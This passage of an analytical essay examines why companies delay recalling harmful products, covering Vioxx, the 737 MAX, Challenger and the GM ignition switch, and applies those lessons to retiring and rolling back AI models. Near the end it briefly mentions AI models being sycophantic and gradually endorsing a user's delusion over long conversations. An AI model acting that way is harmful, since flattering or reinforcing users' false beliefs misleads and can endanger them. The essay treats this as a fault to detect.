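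To tell these apart, Biyalogorsky and colleagues modeled how a manager revises a belief about something specific, such as market share. The manager can properly base the revised belief on the new figures and on his earlier estimate of market share. His earlier opinion of the product as a whole should not affect it, because liking a product is no evidence about its market share. They found that this improper influence of initial optimism was the main driver of escalation, and that it also affected managers who had not made the launch decision.

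Schultze (2012) found that people who had started a course of action did judge later information about it in a biased way, which partly explained why they invested more money. The two results are compatible. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an experiment with 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad outcomes both contribute to escalation but neither is necessary. An AI executive who takes over a model from a colleague may therefore be less defensive about it, but she isn't impartial if she spent the past year telling customers how good it was.

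*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) tested a change of decision maker on 123 employees of an international engineering firm, most of them technical staff. Each read that the firm had set aside $100,000 to win a sale, that $60,000 had been spent, and that a competitor would probably get the order. They could save the remaining $40,000 or spend it for a 20% chance of earning back the full $100,000. Unlike Staw's case, this one had a right answer on the figures given, which was to save the money, because spending it would return only $20,000 on average. Telling participants that a predecessor had authorized the spending reduced escalation, but only under some conditions. Telling them that the original decision had been sensible should have made it easier to give up, but it did not reduce escalation.

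Some evidence also comes from real firms. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 California banks for nine years. Banks set aside more for bad loans and wrote more of them off after senior managers left, but not after outside directors left. Escalation predicts this, since the managers had approved the loans and the outside directors mostly had not. But the new managers may be no more objective than the people they replaced, because new managers also like to declare losses early, so that their predecessors take the blame and later results look better.

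### Exit barriers

Some behavior that looks like pride may have nothing to do with psychology. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an essay on this research, argues that the convincing examples of people continuing to fund failing projects mostly involve organizations, and probably have causes such as competition. Economists had already described several such causes as exit barriers, the costs and ties that keep a company in a business it would otherwise leave.

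Michael Porter described exit barriers in *Please Note Location of Nearest Exit* (1976). Some are physical, such as specialized equipment that nobody else would buy. Others come from links between businesses. If two products share a factory and one is discontinued, the other has to cover the full cost of the building, so closing a loss-making product can make a profitable one look worse. A withdrawal may also make customers wonder whether the company will support its other products, and lenders wonder what else is wrong.

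Porter's last group of barriers concerns managers. A person who has run one business for years may have skills that are worth little elsewhere in the firm, and closing the business can mark him as a failure. He is often also the main source of information about how the business is doing. Unlike Staw's students, he may know that the product is failing and still be acting in his own interest when he defends it.

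Kathryn Harrigan published research in 1980 on declining industries, including cigars, rayon and the vacuum tubes that transistors replaced. She found that strategic ties could keep a firm in a shrinking market even when it had little money still invested in its plant. A company known for the quality of its whole range, or one whose customers bought several products together, had reasons to keep a weak product, and those reasons would not show in the product's own accounts.

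These barriers apply to AI to different degrees. Chips aren't specialized to one model, so the physical barrier to retiring a model is low. Sharing also works differently, because one model may run a chat application, an API and an internal coding assistant. If a fault matters only in the chat application, the company still has to decide what happens to the other two products, and their managers will want a say. The largest barrier is probably the signal a rollback sends. Customers will take it as a sign that the company's testing failed, and they may doubt the next release.

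All these barriers remain after a change of personnel, which could in principle distinguish them from self-justification. In real cases the two usually occur together.

### Vioxx

Merck, the American drug company, began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. It was meant to be easier on the stomach than older drugs, and the VIGOR trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, showed that it was. The trial compared Vioxx with naproxen, an established painkiller, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis over a median of nine months. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach and gut problems but more heart attacks, 17 against 4 in the published analysis. Three more heart attacks in the Vioxx group came to light later. In 2005 the journal's editors complained that the article had left these three out although at least two of its authors knew of them.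 The authors replied that the three had occurred after a cutoff date they had set in advance.

Without a placebo group, the fivefold difference in heart attacks could mean either that Vioxx caused them or that naproxen prevented them. Merck publicly favored the second explanation. This was reasonable because naproxen makes blood platelets less likely to clump, as aspirin does, and Merck could point to other trials in which Vioxx looked no worse than a placebo. But naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks to explain the whole difference, while aspirin had prevented 44% of first heart attacks in a large trial of male doctors.

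Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, had at first been less comfortable. When he saw the results in March 2000, he wrote to colleagues that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there" and that the drug's mechanism had caused them, as they had feared. The company's press release later that month gave the naproxen explanation. In 2001 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reprimanded Merck for promotion that played down the heart attacks, and in 2002 the agency added information about them to the label.

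Vioxx stayed on sale for almost four years after VIGOR's publication. In 2003 it brought in $2.5 billion, about 11% of Merck's revenue. A trial called APPROVe then tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon, comparing it with a placebo in about 2,600 patients. Those on Vioxx had nearly twice the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, 2004, about a week after learning the result, and its shares fell by more than a quarter that day.

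In *The Lancet* in December 2004, Peter Jüni and colleagues combined the Vioxx trials in the order in which their results had become available. They calculated that by the end of 2000 the data already showed that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of a heart attack, and they found that naproxen's protective effect was small. The cardiologist Eric Topol complained that neither Merck nor the FDA had ever insisted on a trial designed to measure this risk. That weakens the case for the delay in withdrawing the drug, because waiting helps only if more evidence is coming.

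The case fits escalation only loosely. The theory predicts that a drug is more likely to be withdrawn once the people who launched it have been replaced, and Scolnick had retired as head of research by the time of the withdrawal. His successor, Peter Kim, had not launched the drug. But the chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, had been in charge since 1994, and he withdrew Vioxx although he believed Merck could have kept selling it with a stronger warning. An FDA advisory panel later voted 17 to 15 that the drug could return to the market. In 2006, an inquiry commissioned by Merck's board concluded that executives had acted in good faith. They may well have done so even if escalation affected their judgment, because people who persuade themselves that a risk is low sincerely believe it.

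### The 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. On March 10, 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia after a similar failure, killing 157. Airlines kept flying passengers on the MAX during the four and a half months between the crashes.

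Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), knew about the hazard within days of the first crash. They reminded pilots how to respond to it, and Boeing began to rewrite the software. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, or one every two or three years. The public learned of the estimate a year later, at a congressional hearing.

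The FAA was deciding whether the plane could fly for some months until the new software was ready, so that figure doesn't prove it was reckless. At one crash every two or three years, the chance of a crash in any given five months is between 13% and 19%. On the FAA's assumptions, the risk that winter would have been much lower, because the estimate covered a future fleet of about 4,800 planes and Boeing had delivered only a few hundred. But the FAA wrongly assumed that nearly all crews would recognize the failure and react within seconds. This made its *p*, in the terms used above, too low, which is why it waited for the software.

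Several parties with different stakes argued for continued flight. In November 2018 a Boeing vice president, Mike Sinnett, told the American Airlines pilots' union, which was pressing for faster action, that nobody had concluded that MCAS was the sole cause of the crash. After the second crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called President Trump to say that the plane was safe. American and Southwest kept flying it, although the union for American's flight attendants wanted it grounded. The FAA's acting head said on March 12 that he saw no basis for a grounding. China had grounded the plane the day before, and the European Union did so that day. The United States grounded it on March 13, after satellite data showed that the two crashed flights had taken similar paths.

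The FAA had certified the MAX and was one of the last major regulators to ground it, which fits the idea that people defend what they approved. However, European regulators had accepted that certification and still acted sooner. Muilenburg is also an awkward example, because Boeing launched the MAX in 2011, four years before he became chief executive. He oversaw its entry into service, but others had made the original choice. His conduct fits inherited optimism better than self-justification, and it fits exit barriers at least as well as either. Boeing had thousands of MAX orders and no other new single-aisle jet to offer. It had also promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training, so admitting that MCAS demanded special skill would have been expensive.

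### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Vioxx, the 737 MAX and the faulty ignition switch that General Motors left in its cars for years are famous because people died. Suppose a hundred companies receive an ambiguous warning and keep selling, and the product turns out to be safe in ninety cases. People write books only about the other ten, and readers of those books would conclude that companies ignore warnings, when all hundred may have made the same defensible bet.

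Mistaken withdrawals get even less attention. Merrell Dow stopped selling Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, in 1983 because of lawsuits alleging that it caused birth defects. Later research did not support that claim, and in 2013 the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under another name, after thirty years in which pregnant women in the United States had no approved treatment for morning sickness. Managers may learn from either kind of mistake. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that persisting with a failing project affects later escalation differently from dropping a promising one.

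The usual counterexample is Johnson & Johnson's recall of Tylenol. In autumn 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. Within a week, the company recalled about 31 million bottles nationwide, which cost it more than $100 million. Tylenol held over a third of the American market for painkillers of its kind and was among the company's most profitable products. Its market share collapsed, but the company brought it back in tamper-resistant packaging, and it regained most of the lost share within about a year.

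This shows that a company can remove a leading product quickly, but it is a weak test of escalation because the poisoner was an outsider, nobody at Johnson & Johnson had to admit a mistake, and the company could offer tablets in exchange for capsules. Its later decision to put the capsules back on sale is less well known but more relevant. The company stopped selling capsules over the counter only after a woman in New York State died from another poisoned one in February 1986.

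In the closest AI case, OpenAI also reversed its decision quickly. It launched its April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite some testers' unease and began to roll it back within days.

### How quickly companies recall products

Statistical studies of recalls avoid some of this selection because they include hundreds of forgotten recalls. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, published in 2021 by Kaitlin Wowak, George Ball, Corinne Post and David Ketchen, is one of the largest. It covers 4,271 recalls of drugs and medical devices by 92 listed companies between 2002 and 2013. For the most dangerous defects, companies with women on the board announced a recall 28 days sooner after learning of the problem than companies with all-male boards, a reduction of about 35%. For minor defects, where managers have more choice about whether to recall, companies with more women on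 the board made about 12 more recalls each.

Twenty-eight days is a large difference for a product that can kill. It suggests that the speed of a recall depends partly on who is in charge, not only on the engineering. But directors were not randomly assigned to companies, and companies that appoint women may also differ in other ways that speed up recalls, such as better reporting of defects. Boards seldom vote on individual recalls, so any influence is probably indirect. The data also exclude the most stubborn cases, in which companies never recalled the product.

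The study does not test escalation directly, since it does not record whether the people deciding on a recall had approved the product or joined after its launch. It also does not establish that women are less prone to defend past decisions.

Research on car recalls suggests that managers may also delay to protect the share price. In *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (2017), Meike Eilert and colleagues found that carmakers took longer to recall vehicles when the problem was more severe, although investors punished delay. Severe problems may take longer to investigate, but admitting them also costs the company more. In *Hiding in the Herd* (2022), Ujjal Mukherjee and colleagues found that about 73% of the car recalls they studied came in clusters, soon after another recall. The fall in share price was up to 67% larger for the company that went first than for those that followed.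 A newly hired executive would have the same reason to wait for a competitor to go first.

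## The view that companies miss the warnings

A product can also stay in service because nobody with the power to remove it understands that it is dangerous. Staff may have grown used to the fault, or each of them may know only part of the story. This explanation is the main rival to those based on interests. Its best-known version comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986.

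### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals in a joint of one of its two solid rocket boosters had failed in unusually cold weather. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had recommended against launching. The usual explanation was that NASA needed to fly often to earn enough from carrying commercial satellites, so managers overrode the engineers and broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, calls this the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers weigh costs against benefits and knowingly accept harm to others.

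Vaughan had expected to confirm this view. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the launch had looked like "a typical case of misconduct". She then studied interviews and an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents, and found that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules.

Her own explanation is the normalization of deviance. Booster seals had come back damaged from several earlier flights. Each time, the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters first treated the damage as an increased risk. They then looked for a cause, usually found one peculiar to that flight, and fixed it. After calculating that the seals could tolerate such damage, they classed it as an acceptable risk. The next flights often came back clean, which seemed to confirm the analysis. When damage reappeared, the group compared it with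 the damage it had already accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed for none.

The group did not fully understand why the boosters behaved as they did, and its doubts grew. But more testing would have halted flights for a long time, and concern about cost and schedule discouraged that. Vaughan argues that this pressure worked at a "prerational level", by shaping what people regarded as normal before they consciously weighed anything. Senior officials could not easily correct the group. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so they relied on briefings from the people who worked on them. They could challenge the analysis they were given, but could not easily see what it left out. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy because it results from the division of labor, without anyone having to hide anything.

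The evening before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone. The contractor's engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, and NASA managers found errors in them. The contractor's administrators left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and came back recommending launch. Nobody at the other sites knew that the engineers still objected. After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers compared temperature with seal damage across all the earlier launches and found a clear relationship. The engineers had the data for that comparison but had never made it.

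The presidential commission on the accident judged the reversal more harshly, concluding that the contractor's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan also gives interests a large role. She traces the schedule pressure to political bargains that made cheap, routine spaceflight a priority, and denies only that managers knowingly put the schedule ahead of lives. She does not claim that managers never make such calculations. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies that found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two, but also a price-fixing case in which executives knew they were breaking the law.

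Vaughan expects a successor in the same post, with the same briefings and deadlines, to make much the same choices, whereas the theory of escalation of commitment gives some reason to expect a new decision maker to do better.

### The GM ignition switch

General Motors (GM) used a faulty ignition switch in several small cars, starting with the Saturn Ion in 2002 and the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004. The switch turned so easily that a heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes, and disabled the airbags. GM did not begin a recall until February 2014.

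GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took so long. His findings are detailed, but he had a conflict of interest because he chaired a law firm that served as GM's outside counsel (Insurance Journal, 2014). GM later admitted many of the same facts to settle criminal charges, which corroborates much of his account. Prosecutors attached those admissions to the *Verified Complaint* (2015) of the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

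### What GM's staff did not know

Valukas told the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014) that the engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not realize that turning the key to "accessory" disabled the airbags. They knew that cars were stalling, but according to NBC News' *GM Report*, they classed the fault as a "convenience" issue. The label mattered because engineers weigh the repair of an inconvenience against its cost, whereas a safety defect requires a recall. Valukas wrote that the classification "directly impacted the level of urgency", in a passage quoted in MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

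The committees did little to correct the mistake. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, says engineers brought two possible "Best Solutions" to a review committee in March 2005, neither of which improved the switch itself. GM closed that inquiry without action, and a second one also ended without a repair. Staff used the term "GM nod" for meetings at which everyone agreed on a plan and then did nothing. According to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), Valukas complained of an "astonishing number of committees" and could not establish who had made the decisions.

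In April 2006 the engineer in charge of the switch, Ray DeGiorgio, approved a stronger version for new cars. The supplier had designed it five years earlier, so according to Automotive News Europe (2014) the change cost GM nothing. But he kept the old part number, against GM's normal practice. Investigators later noticed that airbags were failing in older Cobalts but not in newer ones, and could not see why, because the switch appeared to be the same in both. When one of them asked DeGiorgio in 2012 about relevant changes, he said there had been none. He later told Valukas that he did not remember making the change.

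GM as an organization had most of the answer much earlier. Some employees understood by 2001 that turning the ignition switch off would disable the airbags. A crash recorder showed the switch in the "accessory" position after a fatal Cobalt crash in July 2005, and an engineering note from March 2007 mentioned DeGiorgio's change. That year, a Wisconsin police officer and researchers at Indiana University each connected the switch to the airbags while studying a crash that had killed two teenagers. GM's own investigators did not measure the force needed to turn the switch until March 2012, when they took measurements at a salvage yard using scales made for weighing fish.

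Greed is a poor explanation for much of this. Nobody at GM profited from failing to try the fish scales sooner, and not giving the redesigned switch a new part number saved no money. But it hid the fact that DeGiorgio had originally approved a switch that failed GM's specification, so he may have been protecting himself.

### What cost and fear of the regulator explain

In 2002 the supplier told DeGiorgio that bringing the switch up to specification might cause delay, extra cost and problems with its other components. He went ahead without the change, writing that he was "tired of the switch from hell". In 2005 GM's engineers rejected several repairs because none represented "an acceptable business case". One of these repairs, a change to the head of the key, would have cost less than a dollar a car.

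Officials and the company drew opposite conclusions from this. In *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, a federal inspector general said that GM "chose not to because of the cost". GM's press release, republished by the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, said that Valukas had found no evidence of any employee trading safety for cost. Both statements could be true in a narrow sense, because engineers who believed that stalling was an inconvenience would have thought they were giving up convenience, rather than safety, to save money.

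But they had reason to doubt that belief. The Cobalt's performance manager argued at the time that a sudden loss of power steering and brakes was a potential safety problem, and that GM should fix it whatever the cost. He did not know about the airbags, and he lost the argument. In March 2010 GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated steering fault and accepted that losing power steering was a safety defect by itself. It still did not recall them for the switch, which could disable the power steering along with other systems. *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, from the Center for Auto Safety, points out that stalling had been the subject of more than 300 safety recalls. In GM's defense, the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had agreed in 2005 that stalls were not always safety issues.

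The wording of a 2005 bulletin to dealers is harder to excuse. An earlier notice had warned of a "stall", but a senior manager had that word left out of the new bulletin to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, although he knew customers would use it. A dealer who searched for "stall" would therefore not find the bulletin, which offered a free key insert. Only about 430 customers received one.

The number of deaths is still uncertain. GM first counted 13 and later acknowledged 15. A compensation fund that GM paid for then accepted 124 of the 473 death claims it received, according to the final report reprinted by Autoblog (2015). The fund did not establish that the switch caused those 124 deaths, although CNNMoney (2015) reported that it had. To pay families quickly, the fund made no engineering finding on the cause of each crash and ignored any driver fault. The files for 74% of the accepted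 death claims contained clear evidence of another possible contributing factor, such as speeding, alcohol or an unfastened seat belt. The switch may have caused fewer than 124 deaths, or more if some families never filed a claim.

### Why the two explanations are hard to separate

Interests can keep a company ignorant by affecting what it measures, since someone has to pay for a test and bear the consequences of its result. NASA's booster group lacked an explanation partly because getting one would have grounded the shuttle. GM's count of deaths covered crashes in which the switch may have kept the front airbags from working. The Center for Auto Safety objected that treating the fault as an airbag defect limited GM's liability and the number of victims counted.

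Interests also affect which side bears the burden of proof. NASA normally required engineers to show that a launch was safe. On the eve of the Challenger launch, the booster engineers were in effect asked to show that it was unsafe, and several said afterwards that they "didn't have the data to convince NASA". In 2013, NHTSA officials told GM that it tended to focus on proving that a problem was not a safety defect.

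The earlier comparison of waiting with removal shows how much this can matter. With *p* as the chance that the product is harmful, *H* as a month of harm and *L* as the loss from a mistaken removal, a company should remove the product once

*p* > *L* / (*H* + *L*).

A company that insists on being 95% sure that a model is harmful before removing it is acting as if a mistaken removal were 19 times as bad as a month of harm. Few managers would defend that ratio if asked, but they can adopt it without noticing by saying that the evidence is not yet conclusive.

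The written evidence is also biased, because employees learn which doubts to put on paper. The ABA Journal article *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* reports that a 2008 training presentation advised GM staff to replace "problem" with "issue, condition, matter" and "defect" with "does not perform to design". An investigator who finds few documents that mention danger may wrongly conclude that nobody saw any. Hindsight creates the opposite bias by making scattered clues look like an obvious pattern. An article in the ACC Docket, a magazine for corporate lawyers, questions whether Valukas adequately showed that the lawsuits had a trend for GM's lawyers to notice.

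Even senior executives' ignorance is ambiguous. Valukas found that the chief executive, Mary Barra, had not known about the defect. At a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing, published as *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), Representative Diana DeGette replied that this ignorance was alarming and did not absolve GM's leaders, who are responsible for the systems that reveal safety problems.

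### Tests that could tell them apart

Despite this overlap, the two explanations predict different behavior in some situations.

| Situation | If staff missed the danger | If interests kept the product in service |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence becomes clear | They act quickly | They delay and find new reasons to wait |
| Someone proposes a cheap test | They agree to it | They block it, narrow it or withhold the result |
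| A unit with no revenue at stake sees the same evidence | It acts no faster | It acts sooner |

GM handled the problem badly once the evidence was clear. In May 2012 its engineers confirmed with proper equipment that most of the older cars had weak switches, and they already knew that a weak switch could disable the airbags. GM issued the recall about 20 months later. Federal rules allow five working days to report a safety defect. During those 20 months, staff discussed how to make the repair affordable, whether GM would have enough parts, and how to explain why newer cars were unaffected. In June 2013 a young man died in Quebec when his Cobalt left the road and the airbag failed to deploy. The matter entered GM's formal recall process that November, and the decision took another 87 days, though GM had just told NHTSA that this stage took 13 days on average.

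Some of GM's reasons for waiting were reasonable, since owners gain little from learning that their car is dangerous if nobody can repair it. But GM could have repeated its 2005 advice to take nonessential items off the key ring. Missing information therefore explains much of what happened up to 2011, but very little of what happened after May 2012. GM had the cost of a recall, lawsuits and its own record of delay to worry about. It was probably not protecting revenue from the Cobalt, because it had stopped making the car in 2009.

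The evidence on measurement is mixed. Nobody seems to have stopped GM's engineers from testing the switch, which suggests neglect. But keeping the word "stall" out of the bulletin made the fault harder for outsiders to detect. Opposition to a test is generally more revealing when the test is inexpensive. NASA's managers could object to grounding the shuttle for months because of the expense alone, but they could not have objected to a chart of existing data for that reason.

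The comparison with people who had no revenue at stake is also inconclusive. The Wisconsin police officer and the Indiana researchers found the connection years before GM did, but they were studying one crash in depth, while GM's staff had thousands of complaints to sort through. NHTSA, which also had no revenue at stake, asked GM about Cobalt airbags in 2007 and still did not identify the switch, partly because GM never shared what it knew.

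### Faults that show only in long conversations or across many users

Many faults in AI models are harder to detect than a weak switch. A model may answer single questions well but gradually come to endorse a user's delusion over a conversation of several hundred messages. A test that grades the answer to a single question will not reveal this, however often the developer repeats it.

A fault too rare to show up in a sample of conversations can still occur many times a day. Suppose a model responds dangerously in one conversation out of 10,000. A team that reads 1,000 conversations chosen at random has less than a 10% chance of seeing a case. If the model handles 10 million conversations a day, it will respond dangerously in about 1,000 of them. Complaints about these responses may reach different support staff, who can explain each one away as the result of a strange prompt or a troubled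 user, much as NASA's engineers found a separate cause for each damaged seal.

A developer can also come to treat a fault as normal over successive versions. If it approves each new snapshot that is no more than 2% worse than the last on some measure of harm, ten releases could make the model about 22% worse without any single step looking alarming. Comparing every release with a fixed standard would prevent this. Model names can cause the same confusion as GM's part number. Customers who record only a name such as chat-latest, which can be redirected to a new version, may be unable to tell which version produced a bad answer.

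If missing information is the main problem, a developer that tests long conversations and pools user complaints should remove faulty models promptly, without any change in who holds power. A missing test is weak evidence either way. OpenAI was not specifically testing for sycophancy when it released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which could mean that nobody thought such a test was necessary or that no team had a reason to fund one. Better evidence would be how a product team responds when a colleague proposes a test that could block its launch, and whether the team will agree on a failing score before seeing the results.

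Another useful comparison is how quickly a company removes a paid flagship and a free experimental model with similar faults. If it removes the experimental model much sooner on equally good evidence, ignorance cannot fully explain the delay in removing the flagship, though the flagship's users would also lose more from a mistaken removal. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison because they usually know when a company released and removed a model but not when its staff first recognized the fault.

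## The view that revenue and scarce computing power decide

A more economic view gives inertia, pride and ignorance inside a company only a minor role. It holds that a company puts its money and equipment where they earn the most, and that managers who are fond of a product can delay its end but not prevent it. If so, one could predict whether a developer will retire a model mainly from what the chips running it could earn on other work, with little need to know who is attached to the model.

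### Dependence on outsiders

Resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), is a broader version of this idea. Organizations don't produce everything they need, so they have to get money, materials, staff and permits from outsiders, who can attach conditions. Pfeffer and Salancik argued that these conditions often explain an organization's behavior better than its leaders' wishes do.

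An outsider has more influence if the organization badly needs what the outsider supplies, if the outsider is free to withhold it, and if the organization has few other places to get it. An organization may badly need something it spends little on. Electricity may be 1% of an office's costs, but the office cannot open without it. Salancik tested the idea when the government was pressing American defense contractors to employ women, by looking at how the contractors answered inquiries about doing so. Those that relied more on government orders tended to be more responsive. That supports the theory, although answering an inquiry is a much smaller concession than giving up a product.

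Organizations also try to become less dependent, for example by signing long contracts or using several suppliers. So the theory does not predict that they will simply obey whoever pays them.

The theory implies that a business customer that would cancel its contract if a faulty AI model disappeared can influence the developer directly, because the developer needs the revenue. A person whom the model harms, but who pays nothing for it, can influence the developer only through someone the developer depends on, such as a regulator, a court or a customer who reads about the harm in the news.

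### How Intel left memory chips

Robert Burgelman's *Fading Memories* (1994) describes how Intel moved its capacity out of memory chips before its leaders decided to leave that business. Intel started in 1968 as a maker of memory chips. Its early success came from DRAM, the chips that hold the data a computer is working on, and in 1974 it had more than 80% of that market. Japanese manufacturers then made the chips more cheaply and with fewer defects, which was largely why Intel's share had fallen to little more than 1% by 1984, though its executives still thought of Intel as a memory company.

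A chip factory makes chips on disks of silicon called wafers, and it can start only so many wafers a week. Intel's finance and production staff had a rule that wafers went first to the product with the highest margin per wafer, meaning its sales revenue minus the cost of making it. As DRAM prices fell, microprocessors earned more per wafer than DRAM, so the staff kept giving them a larger share. By late 1984 only one of Intel's eight factories was making DRAM, although top managers had not decided to leave the business.

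Intel's chief executive, Gordon Moore, and its president, Andrew Grove, decided to leave the memory business in 1985. In his book *Only the Paranoid Survive*, Grove recalled asking Moore what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore said he would get Intel out of memories. Grove then asked why the two of them shouldn't walk out of the door, come back in and do it themselves. They were imagining a decision maker with no past choices to defend, which is the remedy implied by the theory of escalation. By then, however, the rule had left Intel with little memory business to give up.

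Loyalty to DRAM still cost Intel a good deal. The rule covered factory capacity but not research, and in 1984 Intel was still spending about a third of its research budget on DRAM. Grove also described how managers believed, almost as religious dogma, that Intel needed memory chips to develop its manufacturing methods and that its sales staff needed a full range of products to offer. Even after the decision, he let the manager in charge of memory development keep working on a product that both of them knew Intel would not sell. Customers were hardly bothered when the sales staff finally told them of the decision, and some remarked that it had taken Intel a long time.

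The case partly supports the economic view. A rule that finance staff apply routinely can take capacity away from a product with powerful defenders, as long as the competing products use the same capacity and accountants can compare their margins. But the shift took about a decade, DRAM was failing in the market anyway, and the same rule would have kept a dangerous chip in production if it had sold well.

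### The same rule applied to processor-hours

AI developers have a comparable shared resource. The same processors can usually run an old model, a new model or a training job, so a planner can ask what an hour on each would earn. Suppose that an old model uses *H* processor-hours a month and earns a margin of *m*₁ per hour, and that a new model would earn *m*₂ per hour. Some customers will be annoyed enough by the change to buy less of the company's other products, which costs it *L* in lost margin. Supporting customers through the change, and refunding some of them, costs *C*. (The letters have new meanings here. Earlier, *H* and *L* stood for the harm from waiting and the loss from a mistaken removal.) If the company can sell the hours it frees, its net gain is

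*H*(*m*₂ − *m*₁) − *L* − *C*.

As a made-up example, let *H* be 1 million hours, *m*₁ $2, *m*₂ $3, *L* $0.4 million and *C* $0.2 million. The new model earns an extra $1 million, so after subtracting *L* and *C*, retiring the old model leaves the company $0.4 million better off in the first month. Without a replacement, *m*₂ is zero and the company loses $2.6 million.

The gain depends heavily on demand for the freed hours. If the company could sell only 80% of them, it would lose $0.2 million by retiring the model.

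A model that few people use can also be expensive to keep. The developer has to keep enough machines ready to answer promptly, so *H* includes hours when those machines are idle. As usage drops, the margin per reserved hour falls until almost any other use of the machines would earn more.

Harm to users affects the result only if it drives away customers or leads to refunds and lawsuits. On these figures alone, the company would keep a model that earned more per hour than anything else it could run and retire one that earned less, whether or not either model was harmful.

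Rollback usually costs little by the same arithmetic, because the previous snapshot can run on the same machines at about the same margin. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for June 6, 2025 report that the company was rolling back an update to o4-mini, one of its smaller models, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. Little revenue could have come to depend on the update in that time.

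### Retirement schedules

The developers' schedules show how long models last when a successor is available. In the table, each model's life starts at its release or, for most API models, on the date in its name, which can be slightly earlier than its release.

| Model | Where | End of access | Life | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | API | January 5, 2026 | 22 months | 189 days |
| Claude Haiku 3 | API | April 20, 2026 | 25 months | 60 days |
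| Claude Opus 4.1 | API | August 5, 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | API | November 30, 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| GPT-5 | API | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | 183 days |
| GPT-4.1 | API | January 14, 2027 | 21 months | 92 days |
| GPT-4.5 | ChatGPT | June 27, 2026 | 16 months | 30 days |
| GPT-5.6 | ChatGPT | December 23, 2026 | 5½ months | About a month |

Anthropic has shortened the notice it gives customers before retiring a model. In January and June 2025, it gave about six months. All five of its dated announcements in 2026 gave between 60 and 62 days, close to its minimum. If staff attached to old models had much say, some of those periods would probably have been longer. One would expect shorter notice if the chips had become more valuable for other work, although Anthropic may simply have settled on a standard procedure.

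Size explains only some of the differences in lifetime. Claude Haiku 3, a small model that was cheap to run, lasted about twice as long as Opus 4.1. But Opus 3, the largest model of its generation, lasted nearly as long as Haiku 3.

How customers pay also seems to matter. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after releasing it, but will keep it in the API until April 2027. API customers pay for each use and have written software around the model. ChatGPT subscribers pay a flat fee, so their use of an old model takes up computing power and brings in no extra revenue, except by keeping some of them from canceling. The difference fits the view that revenue and scarce computing power decide, but fairness could also explain it, because subscribers can switch models without rewriting any software.

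OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, only five months after its release, according to AI Tech Connect's *OpenAI Sets Firm Retirement Dates for GPT-4.5 and o3 in ChatGPT* (2026). It stayed in ChatGPT for almost another year, for paying users who looked for it in their settings. The model was very large, and OpenAI charged API customers $75 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent and $150 for every million it produced. It may have lasted longer in ChatGPT because a subscription lets OpenAI cap how much each person uses an expensive model. OpenAI said it finally retired the model because few people used it and the company wanted to serve its newest models better.

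GPT-5.6 is a harder test because many users still wanted it. OpenAI released it publicly on July 9 (Stan, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, 2026). By late November, according to Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026), OpenAI had set December 23 as its last day in ChatGPT and made GPT-6.2 Sol the default. Blake, in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026), reported that the model's fans considered the replacement inferior. If OpenAI keeps to the date, it will have judged that annoying them does it less harm than keeping the model would. User protests do sometimes succeed, as when OpenAI restored GPT-4o and did not retire it until February 2026.

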